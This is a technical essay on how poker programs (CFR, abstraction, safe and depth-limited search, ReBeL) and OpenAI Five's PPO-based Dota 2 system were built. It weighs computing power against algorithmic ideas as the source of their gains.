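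More hardware accounts for most of the growth in the size of the games solved between 2007 and 2015. Zinkevich and colleagues' largest run took about 1,300 processor-hours. Cepheus ran on 4,800 processors for 68 days and took 900 core-years. That is 7.9 million core-hours, about 6,000 times as much. The game it solved was between 190,000 and 560,000 times as large, so the number of states solved per processor-hour rose only 30- to 90-fold, and some of that must be due to faster processors. This weakens the case that ideas drove progress in poker, at least if progress means solving larger games. Cepheus also used more than 600 times as many core-hours as Pluribus, which played a far bigger game. Pluribus needed so little computing because Brown and Sandholm didn't try to solve six-player poker.

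### Abstraction

Limit hold'em has about 3 × 10^14 information sets. The heads-up no-limit game has 10^160, and no computer could store a regret for each one. Poker researchers therefore ran CFR on an abstraction, a smaller game that treats similar situations as identical and leaves out most bet sizes.

Zinkevich and colleagues sorted hands into ten groups per betting round, using the expected square of the final chance of winning. This separates a middling hand from one that will turn out either excellent or worthless. Sorting by the chance of winning itself would put these hands together. A hand certain to end up with a 50% chance scores 0.25, while a hand equally likely to end up at 100% or 0% scores 0.5.

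By the last betting round, there are 2.4 billion strategically different combinations of private and public cards, which Pluribus's blueprint sorted into 200 groups averaging 12 million each. In the last two rounds, the blueprint considered at most three sizes for the first raise (half the pot, the whole pot, or all remaining chips) and at most two for later raises. It still contained 665 million possible betting sequences, of which training encountered 414 million.

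Grouping hands can also make a player forget earlier rounds. CFR's guarantee depends on perfect recall, which means that a player remembers everything they have seen. Zinkevich and colleagues preserved this by recording a hand's group in every round so far, but Pluribus recorded only the current group and the betting. Recording the earlier groups too would have required up to 1.35 billion combinations in the last round (169 × 200 × 200 × 200) instead of 200. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012) explains that forgetting saves memory but that the resulting regret is in general unknown. *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (2016) constructs a small game in which CFR can settle on a strategy arbitrarily worse than the best available.

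An equilibrium of the abstract game can also be a poor strategy in the real one, because real opponents aren't limited to the abstraction. Suppose a program's abstraction includes only bets of half the pot and the whole pot, and an opponent bets 70% of the pot. To stop bluffs with worthless hands from making money, the program should call 59% of the time. If it treats the bet as a full-pot bet, it calls only half the time, and each bluff gains 15% of the pot on average. If it treats the bet as half the pot, it calls two-thirds of the time, and the opponent makes extra money by betting that amount with strong hands.

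Zinkevich and colleagues measured losses of this kind in two older limit programs. They calculated strategies that won 175 mbb/g from PsOpti4, half of the program that won a 2006 computer poker competition, and 52.5 mbb/g from S2298, which used a finer abstraction. Their ten-group program beat their five-group program by 20 mbb/g. Losses can be far larger in no-limit poker. The older programs that lost more than 3,000 mbb/g in Moravčík and colleagues' test all relied on abstraction. A finer abstraction helps but takes more memory and training. The 2017 and 2019 systems instead recalculated their strategies during play, and *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* replaces the hand-made groups with neural networks.

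### What CFR needs from a game

The regret calculation is not specific to poker. Zhang and colleagues used the same code on Battleship, Liar's dice and a game about dividing troops between battlefields, without adjusting it for each game. But these are all small games with exact rules, and the method becomes impractical as games get larger or their rules become less exact.

To calculate regrets, the program has to try different actions from the same position, so it needs a simulator that can go back to an earlier point. This is trivial for poker, but a StarCraft II program would have to save and restore an entire battle, and there would be far too many possible actions to try them all.

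A game's length is an even bigger obstacle, because every extra decision multiplies the number of information sets. Three options at each of a thousand decisions make about 10^477 sequences, and a StarCraft game involves more decisions than that. Sampling reduces the work per iteration, but the table of regrets still needs an entry for every situation that the program treats as distinct.

The fastest implementations of CFR benefit greatly from a small number of private states, though the algorithm does not strictly require one. Tammelin and colleagues divided limit hold'em into 110,565 parts for different machines to work on. On each iteration, a part needed at most 2,352 probabilities from the central machine, one for each of the 1,176 hands each player might hold. In StarCraft, the hidden information is everything the opponent has built and where it is, and no program could list all the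 possibilities.

### More than two players

In a six-player game, CFR still drives each player's average regret to zero if the players have perfect recall, but it no longer guarantees that their average strategies form a Nash equilibrium. In general, it leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would have done better by committing to one fixed strategy from the start.

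Neller and Lanctot describe a two-player game that is not zero-sum and shows the difference. Monica and Gary are going out. If both choose the film, she gets 2 and he gets 1; if both choose football, she gets 1 and he gets 2; if they choose differently, both get nothing. Suppose they go to the film together half the time and to football together the other half. Each averages 1.5, and neither has any regret, because always choosing their favourite would have averaged only 1. Each player's average strategy is to choose the film half the time and football half the time. If they follow these strategies independently, they end up in different places half the time and average 0.75. Monica would then do better by always choosing the film, so the average strategies are not an equilibrium. The players had no regret only because they coordinated their choices, and averaging each player's strategy separately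 loses that coordination.

Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that averaging has no theoretical advantage in six-player poker. For play after the first betting round, Pluribus's blueprint was the average of snapshots saved every 200 minutes during training, which nearly halved the memory needed. When Pluribus searched during play, it used the strategy from the final iteration to avoid bad actions that linger in an average.

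CFR's lack of a guarantee for games with more than two players may matter unusually little in six-player poker. Good players fold most hands early, so many pots soon come down to two people, and the rest of the hand is close to the two-player games for which the guarantee was proved. A game in which all six players stayed involved to the end would be a harder test of the method.

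## Search during play in poker

A chess program looks ahead from the current position, estimates the value of the positions it could reach, and works back to the best move. It can ignore positions that can no longer arise, but a poker program can't. Before 2017, the leading poker programs mostly looked up each action in a table computed in advance instead of searching during play. Libratus and DeepStack made search work in separate ways, and a third method, which needed less computation, made Pluribus possible.

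### Why a program can't solve a poker position alone

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a coin game to explain the problem. Only your opponent sees how the coin lands, and they can then sell the coin or play. Selling earns them 50 cents if it landed heads and costs them 50 cents if it landed tails. If they play, you guess how it landed. You win a dollar from them if you are right and lose one if you are wrong.

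If you always guess heads, your opponent sells when the coin lands heads, plays when it lands tails, and makes an average of 75 cents a round. If you always guess tails, they do the reverse and average 25 cents. Your best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time and tails the rest. Playing then earns them the same as selling, and their average profit is zero.

If we swap the sale prices, so that tails earns 50 cents and heads costs 50 cents, your best strategy becomes guessing heads three-quarters of the time, even though the rules of the guessing game haven't changed. Similarly, in poker, how often you should call a large bet depends on which hands your opponent bets, and that depends on what those hands would have earned if your opponent had checked.

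Another difficulty arises when a program stops its search before the end of the game, as chess programs do. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win involving scissors counts double. The equilibrium is to throw rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%, and every throw averages zero against an opponent who does this. A search that stops after the first player's throw and uses those zeros as the values rates throwing rock every time as highly as the equilibrium, even though the zeros are correct only if the opponent doesn't adapt.

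### Safe search

A subgame is the part of the game that can still follow from what both players have seen. The simplest way to solve one during play is to assume that everyone has followed the blueprint so far. Suppose your opponent in the coin game's blueprint plays three-quarters of their heads and half of their tails. Heads then makes up 60% of the coins they play, so the search's solution is to guess heads every time. An opponent who notices will stop playing heads. Brown and Sandholm call this method unsafe because it can leave you worse off than the blueprint would.

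Safe methods let the opponent take a fixed payment instead of playing the subgame. The payment equals what their hand would have earned against your blueprint. If your new strategy lets any hand earn more than this, the opponent will enter the subgame with that hand, so the solver has to defend against every hand. One safe method, called maxmargin, pushes each hand's earnings as far below its payment as possible. Brown and Sandholm's improvement, reach solving, also accounts for what the opponent gave up earlier. In the coin game, an opponent who plays on with heads has passed up selling the coin for 50 cents, so you can let heads earn more and defend better against tails.

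The table shows the results of applying these methods to a deliberately bad blueprint, in which you sometimes forfeit the dollar. The reach and blueprint results follow from the rules of the game.

| Strategy after the opponent plays | Guess heads | Guess tails | Give up | Opponent's best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50 cents |
| Unsafe search | 100% | 0% | 0% | 75 cents |
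| Maxmargin | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 37.5 cents |
| Reach with maxmargin | 50% | 50% | 0% | 25 cents |
| Equilibrium | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0 |

In larger games, Brown and Sandholm got better results by giving up the guarantee and setting the payments to estimates of what each hand would earn if both sides played well. This works because a coarse blueprint can estimate values well even if it plays badly. In one test, they solved an abstraction only 0.02% of the size of the full game. Its strategy for the first player lost 112 mbb/g to a perfect opponent, when perfect play would have lost 37. But the abstraction estimated the perfect-play loss at 35, close to the true figure. Search depends more on accurate values than on a good stored strategy, which helps explain why Pluribus could manage with a blueprint that took so little computing power to produce.

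They measured the effect of search in two shortened games small enough for exact calculation. Flop hold'em ends after the second betting round and turn hold'em after the third. The figures below show exploitability in mbb/g. The last column is for reach solving with estimated payments.

| Game | Groups of hands in the blueprint | No search | Unsafe search | Reach with estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
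| Flop hold'em, few bet sizes | 200 | 88.7 | 14.7 | 9.6 |
| | 2,000 | 37.4 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| | 30,000 | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Flop hold'em, more bet sizes | 200 | 283.7 | 65.6 | 49.1 |
| | 2,000 | 165.2 | 38.2 | 37.2 |
| | 30,000 | 41.4 | 396.8 | 8.8 |
| Turn hold'em | 200 | 684.6 | 130.4 | 113.3 |
| | 2,000 | 465.1 | 86.0 | 83.2 |
| | 20,000 | 345.5 | 79.3 | 70.7 |

Reach solving with estimates cut exploitability by a factor of four to nine in every case. Unsafe search usually did about as well, and twice did better, but in one case its exploitability was nearly ten times that of no search.

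Search also handles bets that the blueprint leaves out. Nested solving adds the opponent's actual bet to the game and solves the subgame that follows, repeating this each time the opponent makes another such bet. Brown and Sandholm tested it in flop hold'em on a player whose abstraction lacked a three-quarter-pot bet. Treating that bet as one of the nearest sizes in the abstraction made the player exploitable for 1,465 mbb/g, about twice what a player loses by folding every hand. Nested solving reduced exploitability to 119 mbb/g.

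Libratus used nested solving from the third betting round onwards and always solved to the end of the hand, without grouping similar hands together. Searching that far from the first two rounds would have taken too long, so it played those rounds mostly from its blueprint. The blueprint had to be detailed, so producing it took a lot of computing power.

### Continual re-solving in DeepStack

DeepStack has no blueprint and searches at every decision. Between decisions it keeps only two lists. One is its own range, which is the probability that it would hold each possible hand given how it has played. The other gives, for each hand the opponent might hold, the amount that hand can expect to win. Moravčík and colleagues call the method continual re-solving:

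1. At the start of a hand, DeepStack treats all its possible hands as equally likely and loads starting values for the opponent's hands.
2. When it has to act, it solves a small game tree from the current position with CFR, using the opponent's values as the fixed payments of safe search. It acts on the result and discards the strategy.
3. After its own action, it updates its range. If it would always bet a pair of aces but bet a weak hand only a quarter of the time, a bet makes the aces four times as likely relative to the weak hand. It also replaces the opponent's values with the ones the search found for that action.
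4. When a new public card appears, it removes impossible hands from its range and takes the opponent's values for that card from the last search.
5. When the opponent acts, it changes nothing.

The last step works because the stored values already limit what each of the opponent's hands can gain, whichever action the opponent takes. So DeepStack doesn't have to round an unusual bet to a more common size.

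To keep the tree small, DeepStack stops searching after a few actions and uses a neural network to estimate the values beyond that point. The network avoids the rock-paper-scissors problem by taking both players' ranges as inputs. In *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown shows why this helps. In the version with double stakes for scissors, "rock" has no fixed value, but "rock 80%, paper 10%, scissors 10%" has one, because the opponent's best reply is paper and the first player then loses 0.6 points on average. DeepStack's network likewise takes the pot size, the public cards and the probability of each hand for each player, and outputs a value for every hand. The ranges change on every iteration of CFR, so the program must rerun the network each time.

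Moravčík and colleagues proved that if the network's error is below ε and each search runs for T iterations, the strategy's exploitability is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. Stopping after four actions reduces the tree from 10^160 decision points to at most 10^17, which is still far too many. DeepStack therefore considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and betting everything. That leaves about 10^7 decision points, which one graphics card can solve in under five seconds, but the proof no longer applies. The test that found no weakness in DeepStack can't replace the proof, because it gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

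### Letting the opponent choose how to continue

DeepStack's network took a lot of computation to train because it had to learn equilibrium values for every combination of ranges. Brown and colleagues found a way to stop a search early that needs less computation. At the cutoff, their method lets the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game. The opponent has to make the same choice in all situations they can't tell apart. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the choices could be "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors". The searcher then has to guard against all three, which it can do only by playing the 40-40-20 equilibrium.

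Brown and colleagues proved that if the opponent can choose among enough continuation strategies, the solution is part of an equilibrium for the whole game. In practice, a few were enough. The opponent chooses separately at each information set, so ten strategies at each of 100 information sets make 10^100 combinations. In a test on flop hold'em, the program had to respond to a bet size missing from its abstraction. Search with a single value at each cutoff did worse than rounding the bet to a size in the abstraction, but with 16 values it did almost as well as if the abstraction had included the bet. Solving to the end of the game would have required a subgame about 10,000 times larger.

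They then built Modicum, a heads-up no-limit program that took 700 core-hours to train and played on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. In the second betting round, its opponents could continue with the blueprint or with one of three altered versions that folded, called or raised more often. Brown and colleagues tested it against two winners of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, neither of which searched during play. Baby Tartanian8 had trained for about 2 million core-hours and Slumbot for about 250,000. The results are in mbb/g, with 95% confidence intervals.

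| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value at each cutoff | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several continuations | +6 ± 5 | +11 ± 9 |

Search improved Modicum's result against Baby Tartanian8 by 63 mbb/g. The theoretically flawed version with one value per cutoff accounted for 47 of that, and adding continuations accounted for the other 16. Against Slumbot, the gain from continuations was too small to distinguish from chance. Modicum won by narrow margins and did not play against professionals. Libratus had beaten Baby Tartanian8 by 63 mbb/g, so Modicum was probably weaker, as its designers acknowledge.

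Pluribus extended the method to six players. Everyone still in the hand, including Pluribus, chose among four continuations at the cutoff. In Modicum, only the opponent could choose, which made Modicum too cautious. Pluribus normally played the first betting round from its blueprint and searched in all later rounds. With more than two players left in the second round, it looked ahead only to the start of the third round or to the second raise, whichever came first. Its search was unsafe, but it always started from the beginning of the current round and allowed for the possibility that opponents had changed their strategies since then, which made Pluribus harder to exploit.

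In the supplement to the Pluribus paper, Brown and Sandholm call depth-limited search the most important improvement behind the program. They estimate that it reduced the computation and memory needed by "probably at least five orders of magnitude". The comparison appears to be with searching to the end of the hand, as Libratus did. That search grows exponentially with the number of players, and nobody could have run it with six, so the reduction was not measured.

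### Was search worth a 100,000-fold enlargement?

Brown has since argued that poker researchers spent years scaling up their models when search mattered more. His lecture slides, *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), describe how an annual competition between research groups' programs became a contest to build ever larger models. Carnegie Mellon's Claudico came out of that period and lost to professionals in 2015. According to an automatic summary of Brown's TED talk by the service TwinMind, programs of the time acted in about ten milliseconds, while people stopped to think about hard decisions. The papers from his first three years of doctoral research had together made the models 100 times larger. He then tried letting a program think for 20 seconds a hand, and the summary reports that this helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer, a result Brown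 at first thought was a bug.

The summary doesn't identify the experiment, but the turn hold'em results above are the most likely basis. Without search, each tenfold increase in the number of groups reduced exploitability by about 29% on average. At that rate, a stored strategy with 2,000 groups would need about 100,000 times as many to match the same strategy with search. The factor is about 180,000 when starting from 200 groups and about 40,000 when starting from 20,000.

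If this is where the number came from, it is an extrapolation well beyond the data. The third round of turn hold'em has only 55 million strategically different combinations of cards. A program with 2,000 groups could grow at most 28,000-fold before each combination had its own group, when grouping would do no harm. The true factor for that program must therefore be below 28,000.

In flop hold'em, the factor is much smaller and needs no extrapolation. Search with 200 groups matches a stored strategy with roughly 21,000 to 27,000 groups, or 110 to 140 times as many. For the full two-player game, the best evidence comes from Modicum. Its blueprint lost to Baby Tartanian8, which had used about 2,900 times as many core-hours, but with search, Modicum beat it. That comparison is also imperfect, because Baby Tartanian8 was a different program, not just a larger Modicum. Search was clearly worth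 a great deal in poker, but these results support a factor in the hundreds or thousands at least as strongly as one of 100,000.

The turn hold'em experiment measured losses to a perfect opponent, which differ from results against people. The matches against professionals don't isolate the effect of search, because Libratus had search and also a blueprint that took more computing power to produce than Claudico's.

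The figure also doesn't show how much search would help in another game. Search helps so much in poker partly because chance produces so many situations. There are 1,755 strategically different combinations of the first three public cards. A stored strategy has to cover all of them, whereas a search deals only with the cards on the table. Search would help less in a game where chance produces fewer situations.

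### Moving the cost from training to play

A stored strategy takes a lot of computation to produce but almost none to use, whereas search requires computation at every decision. Modicum used four cores for about 20 seconds a hand, so after 31,500 hands it would have used as much computation for playing as for training. At that rate, it would need about 90 million hands to match the 2 million core-hours used to train Baby Tartanian8. Pluribus, at 20 seconds a hand on 28 cores, would match its own training computation after about 80,000 hands. Its match against five professionals lasted only 10,000 hands, so the low training figure gives a fair impression of the experiment's total computation. An online service that ran the program for millions of hands would use most of its computation for play.

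Libratus used a lot of computing power for both training and play. Brown puts its training at 3 million core-hours, a fifth of the usual figure, which would make the gap with Pluribus about 240-fold instead of 1,200-fold. Even the smaller gap is far larger than faster versions of CFR can explain, so search that needs less computation is still the most likely source of most of the reduction.

### Joining search to self-play learning

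These programs used search to improve their play but did not train on the results. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, had already searched during self-play and trained its network on what the search found. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) introduced ReBeL, which does the same for games with hidden information.

ReBeL first turns a game with hidden cards into one in which everything relevant is public. For example, each player might have one card of 13 ranks and tell a referee what they would do with each rank, such as "bet with anything except a three". If the referee looks at that player's card and announces a bet, everyone knows that the player doesn't have a three, and the probability of each other rank rises from 1/13 to 1/12. These shared probabilities and the public actions are together called a public belief state.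 It has a definite value, as a chess position does, if everyone knows the players' strategies.

In training, ReBeL starts from the initial belief state and solves a subgame with CFR or a similar algorithm, using a neural network to estimate the values where the subgame is cut off. It then acts, moves to the next belief state and repeats the process until the game ends. The final result becomes a training example for every belief state along the way. ReBeL takes some actions at random so that it also learns about situations it would otherwise avoid.

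In a real match, a program doesn't know its opponent's strategy, and the coin game shows that searching from assumed beliefs can make its reply predictable. ReBeL avoids this by stopping CFR at a random iteration and using the beliefs from that iteration. The opponent doesn't know which beliefs ReBeL used, so it can't predict the reply. This method lets ReBeL approximate an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. ReBeL reached superhuman performance in heads-up no-limit hold'em with far less expert knowledge than earlier programs.

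The main obstacle to using ReBeL elsewhere is the size of the belief state. A hold'em player can have any of 1,326 two-card hands, few enough for a neural network to handle. In Omaha, where each player has four private cards, there are 270,725 possible hands. Brown said in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that the methods used for poker break down when the number of hidden possibilities is very large, as in the board game Stratego. In 2023, he told the research company Imbue that the ways of using extra computation during play in poker and Go were "relatively domain specific".

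*Student of Games* (2021), from EquiLibre Technologies and Google DeepMind, went furthest towards a general method. A single algorithm combined search, self-play and game-theoretic reasoning to play chess, Go, heads-up no-limit hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a player whose position is mostly hidden. It beat the strongest openly available poker program and the best existing Scotland Yard program. The paper reports strong results in chess and Go, but no record in either. It also proves that the algorithm approaches perfect play as computation and network capacity increase, but does not establish how much computation any particular game would need.

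## Scaled-up self-play in Dota 2

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five's neural network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm that its researchers had published in 2017 and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. The system used nothing like CFR and did no search during matches. When OpenAI (2018) announced that it was beating amateur teams, the company said that researchers, including its own, had generally expected such long games to need fundamentally new methods, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a program sets itself intermediate goals. After the win over OG, OpenAI wrote that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale".

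OpenAI's emphasis on scale could mean that computing power alone made the difference, so that anyone who ran PPO on enough processors would have produced a champion, or only that OpenAI needed no new learning algorithm. OpenAI's qualifications fit the second, weaker reading better. In 2018 it credited existing algorithms only when they had "a reasonable way of exploring" as well as scale, and in 2019 it said that achieving and using the scale had taken most of its research effort. The stronger reading would attribute success in Dota 2 to hardware and success in poker to ideas, but if only the weaker one is right, ideas may have mattered a great deal in both games.

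### Proximal policy optimisation

PPO repeats a cycle in which the program plays for a while, calculates which actions turned out better than expected, and adjusts the network to make those actions more likely. The expectation comes from the network itself, which also predicts future reward. If it predicts 10 and an action leads to 12, that action has an advantage of +2.

An adjustment can easily go too far. The estimated advantages are noisy, and they come from games played under the old policy, so they are a poor guide to a very different one. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by removing the incentive for large changes. Let r be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be the action's advantage. PPO adjusts the network to maximise the average of

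min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

over the actions in the batch. The clip function replaces any r outside the range with the nearest end of the range. OpenAI Five used ε = 0.2, so the range ran from 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose the old policy retreats 30% of the time in some situation, and retreating has an advantage of +2. If the probability stays at 30%, r is 1 and the score is 2. At 36%, r is 1.2 and the score is 2.4. At 60%, r is 2 but the score is still 2.4, so raising the probability beyond 36% gains nothing in this update.

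If the advantage is −2 instead, the score starts at −2, improves to −1.6 when the probability falls to 24%, and then stops improving. The minimum in the formula matters if the probability moves the wrong way, which can happen because all situations share the same network. If the bad action's probability rises to 45%, r is 1.5 and the score is an unclipped −3, so training still pushes the probability back down.

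Schulman and colleagues tested the formula on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, because on one task the unclipped version scored far below the random policy. Penalising large changes instead of clipping them scored 0.74 at best. Researchers have since applied PPO to language models, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes its clipping as a way to approximate older methods, which limit how much the whole policy changes, without their computational overhead.

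### The training system

About 84% of OpenAI Five's 159 million parameters were in a long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of network that carries information from one step to the next. The program needed this memory because fog hides most of the map. Each hero had its own copy of the network, with an extra input identifying the hero it controlled. At each decision, a copy received about 16,000 numbers and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the hero.

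The training system had four main parts:

- Between 80,000 and 172,800 CPUs ran copies of Dota 2.
- Up to 1,440 GPUs ran the network to choose the moves in those games.
- Up to 1,536 further GPUs, called optimisers, calculated the adjustments to the network.
- A central store passed the latest version of the network back to the GPUs that chose the moves.

At the system's peak, each optimiser processed 120 samples of 16 consecutive time steps, giving a batch of 2.9 million time steps across all optimisers. The system processed about one batch every two seconds. By April 2019, it had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2, or 250 years per day of training.

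The optimisers accounted for about 30% of the cost, according to Berner and colleagues. The GPUs that chose the moves accounted for another 30%, the CPUs that ran the games for 30%, and everything else for 10%. If the optimisers cost $3.3 million to $10 million, as estimated earlier, the whole run cost roughly $11 million to $33 million. The figure of 770 petaflop/s-days also covers only the optimisers.

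The network played 80% of its practice games against its current self and 20% against older versions. It played the older versions to avoid forgetting how to beat strategies it no longer met. Each older version had a score, and those with higher scores played more often. When the current network beat an older version, the system lowered that version's score, so practice shifted towards opponents that could still beat the network. Playing older versions makes cycling between strategies less likely but, unlike CFR's averaging, does not guarantee an equilibrium.

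### What the team designed by hand

A single reward for winning or losing after 20,000 decisions gives PPO very little to learn from, so OpenAI also rewarded intermediate achievements that players generally consider good. Winning was worth 5 points, destroying an outer tower 2.25 and each unit of gold 0.006, while dying subtracted 1 point. The team chose these values at the start of the project from its knowledge of the game and changed them little afterwards.

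Destroying a barracks, a building in the enemy base, earned 6 points, more than winning the game. But the system multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, so after half an hour a barracks was worth only 1.3. This stopped the network from concentrating on the late game, when heroes are much more powerful and earn rewards faster. The system also subtracted the enemy team's average reward, so that one side's gain was the other's loss.

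A setting called team spirit controlled how much heroes shared their rewards. Suppose one hero earns 10 points and its four teammates earn nothing, for a team average of 2. With team spirit at 0.3, the hero gets 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 points and each teammate gets 0.6. At 1, they all get 2. OpenAI started with a low value, which made it easier to learn which of a hero's actions had helped, and raised it during training.

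The extra rewards, which drew on the team's knowledge of Dota 2, greatly reduced the computation needed for training, perhaps by a factor of ten. In a simpler one-against-one version of the game, a program rewarded only for winning trained about ten times more slowly and levelled off at semi-professional strength. In a small test of the five-player game, a program with only that reward still learned to beat a hand-written bot consistently, but it needed much more practice than one with the full set of rewards.

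Hand-written scripts bought items, chose which abilities to improve, decided which items to keep in reserve and controlled the courier, a unit that delivers purchases. During training, the system randomly varied the shopping lists using statistics on what people usually buy, which were the only data it used from human games.

A separate program picked the heroes before play began, which was the only stage at which OpenAI Five used search. OpenAI used the network to predict the winner for each of the 4.9 million possible pairs of team line-ups, and the program then searched for the pick that made the opponents' best reply as weak as possible. In the first game against OG, OpenAI Five's predicted chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after the human team's first pick.

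The network received positions, health and other quantities as numbers instead of reading them off a screen. OpenAI said that producing the images for every training game would have required many times as much computation. The network also received all of this information at once, while a human player has to click on different parts of the map to see it.

Random variation in the training games did much to help OpenAI's programs explore. In March 2017, an early one-against-one program beat other bots but got confused when it played people. OpenAI began varying the units' health, speed and starting level in training, and the program started to beat people. When one tester kept winning, the team increased the variation and the tester began to lose. In the five-player game, the heroes always lost early on to Roshan, a powerful monster, and would have learned to avoid it permanently, so the team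 randomised its health.

Some of this design work was unnecessary. OpenAI penalised heroes for leaving randomly assigned parts of the map, to stop all five from moving as a group, but the penalty showed little benefit in a later test.

### What the experiments showed

Berner and colleagues measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system in which random play scores 0 and a player rated 8.3 points higher than an opponent wins about 80% of games. The hand-written bot rated about 105 and the version that beat OG rated 254. Most of their experiments lasted about a week, used an eighth of the batch size of Rerun (OpenAI's second full run), and tracked progress only up to a rating of 175. They usually ran each setting once. Four runs with identical settings differed by about 2 points.

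In one experiment, training with a batch eight times as large reached a TrueSkill rating of 175 about 2.5 times as fast, but it used eight times as many machines and so needed about 3.2 times as much computation. Some of OpenAI Five's computation may therefore have shortened training without improving play. If the same ratio held throughout training, OpenAI could have reached the same strength with under a third of the computation by using fewer machines and training for longer. Berner and colleagues suspect that large batches become more efficient later in training, but they didn't test this.

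Data quality had larger effects in the experiments. At first, the machines running the games sent data to the optimisers only after a game ended. By then the data could be hours old and thousands of adjustments out of date, and learning from it was often useless or harmful. In the final system, the machines sent data after every 34 seconds of play. Even a deliberate delay of about eight network versions, or a few minutes, slowed learning significantly.

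Reusing data was just as harmful. Schulman and colleagues designed PPO to make several passes over the same data, but in Dota 2, using each sample two or three times roughly halved the speed of learning. With about six uses per sample, the program never reached a rating of 75, which was still well below that of the hand-written bot. The team increased reuse by running fewer games, which also reduced their variety. Even so, the experiment helps explain the size of the system. The optimisers needed a constant supply of fresh games, and most of the budget went on generating them.

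Another experiment varied the horizon, which determines how quickly PPO discounts future rewards. With a three-minute horizon, a reward three minutes away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continued its training with longer ones. Its win rate against its earlier self kept rising up to horizons of 6 to 12 minutes, with diminishing gains. This is good evidence that PPO could handle long games, whose length had been the main reason to expect it to fail. In OpenAI's comparison, the longest setting in the original PPO paper halved the weight of a reward after only half a second.

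Early training results can mislead. In a short test, training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than training with 17, and Berner and colleagues hypothesised that a full-scale run would take about 20% longer. But OpenAI had already spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes. The system's play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of players and was improving too slowly to reach professional level before the match with OG.

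The team never tested many of its other choices separately, including some large ones, because each experiment cost too much. It also never compared PPO with other algorithms at full scale. Early in the project, the team considered several alternatives but kept PPO because it was the first to show progress. OpenAI Five therefore shows that PPO was sufficient, but a different algorithm might have needed far less computing power.

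### Surgery

Both Dota 2 and OpenAI's program changed during training. Restarting after every change would have taken too long, so the team developed techniques it called surgery to transfer a trained network to a new design or game version.

A single output of OpenAI's Dota 2 system originally decided both where a hero walked and where it placed a ward, an item that reveals part of the map. OpenAI noticed that heroes often dropped wards in the direction they were walking, so it split the output into two identical copies that could learn separately.

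Enlarging a layer of the network took more care. The team gave the new units random incoming connections and set their outgoing connections to zero, so the units at first had no effect on the program's play. Training then strengthened any connections that proved useful. The same method worked for new inputs. It did not work for doubling the size of the LSTM, whose output feeds back into itself, so the team instead used random values small enough not to weaken the program's play noticeably.

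OpenAI had to introduce changes to the game gradually. A dead hero can pay to return immediately, and a script originally decided when to do so. When OpenAI gave the network this decision in every game at once, it chose badly, and the heroes began adapting their whole strategy to teammates and opponents who misused the option. OpenAI then let the network decide in a small share of practice games and slowly raised that share to 100%.

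The team couldn't easily remove parts of the network through surgery, so obsolete ones stayed in place. One member discovered by accident that setting 128 leftover parameters to zero produced a version that beat the original in about 55% of games, though nobody knew why.

### Rerun

OpenAI trained a second network from scratch, called Rerun, between May and July 2019, mainly to find out how much surgery had saved. Rerun took 150 petaflop/s-days to train, about a fifth of the original's total, and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It was still improving when the team stopped training. Starting again after each of the 20 or so major changes, at 150 petaflop/s-days each time, would have taken about 3,000 in total. Berner and colleagues call this comparison naive, since the team would have made fewer changes if each had required a restart.

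The final design needed less than a fifth of the original's computation to reach the same strength. Rerun's rating was 245 after 33 days and 258 after 42, so it probably passed 254, the rating of the version that beat OG, on about day 39 of 55. By then it would have used about 110 petaflop/s-days, a seventh of the original's total.

Part of this saving came from avoiding rework. The original agent first trained under older rules, with a smaller network and fewer inputs, and had to adapt each time something changed. Its training also included experiments that the team later reversed. Another part of the saving may come from Rerun's smaller batches, which were a third the size of the original run's largest ones and probably used computation more efficiently.

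The rest is knowledge of which network, inputs and settings worked. The best evidence that this knowledge mattered comes from an early version of OpenAI Five, which lost to professionals in August 2018 at The International, the annual world championship. OpenAI attributed the later victory over OG to eight times more training compute, and reported that the new version beat the August one in 99.9% of games. OpenAI gave the new version's total as 800 petaflop/s-days, which implies about 100 for the August version. Rerun therefore reached the strength that beat OG with about as much computation as the August version had used.

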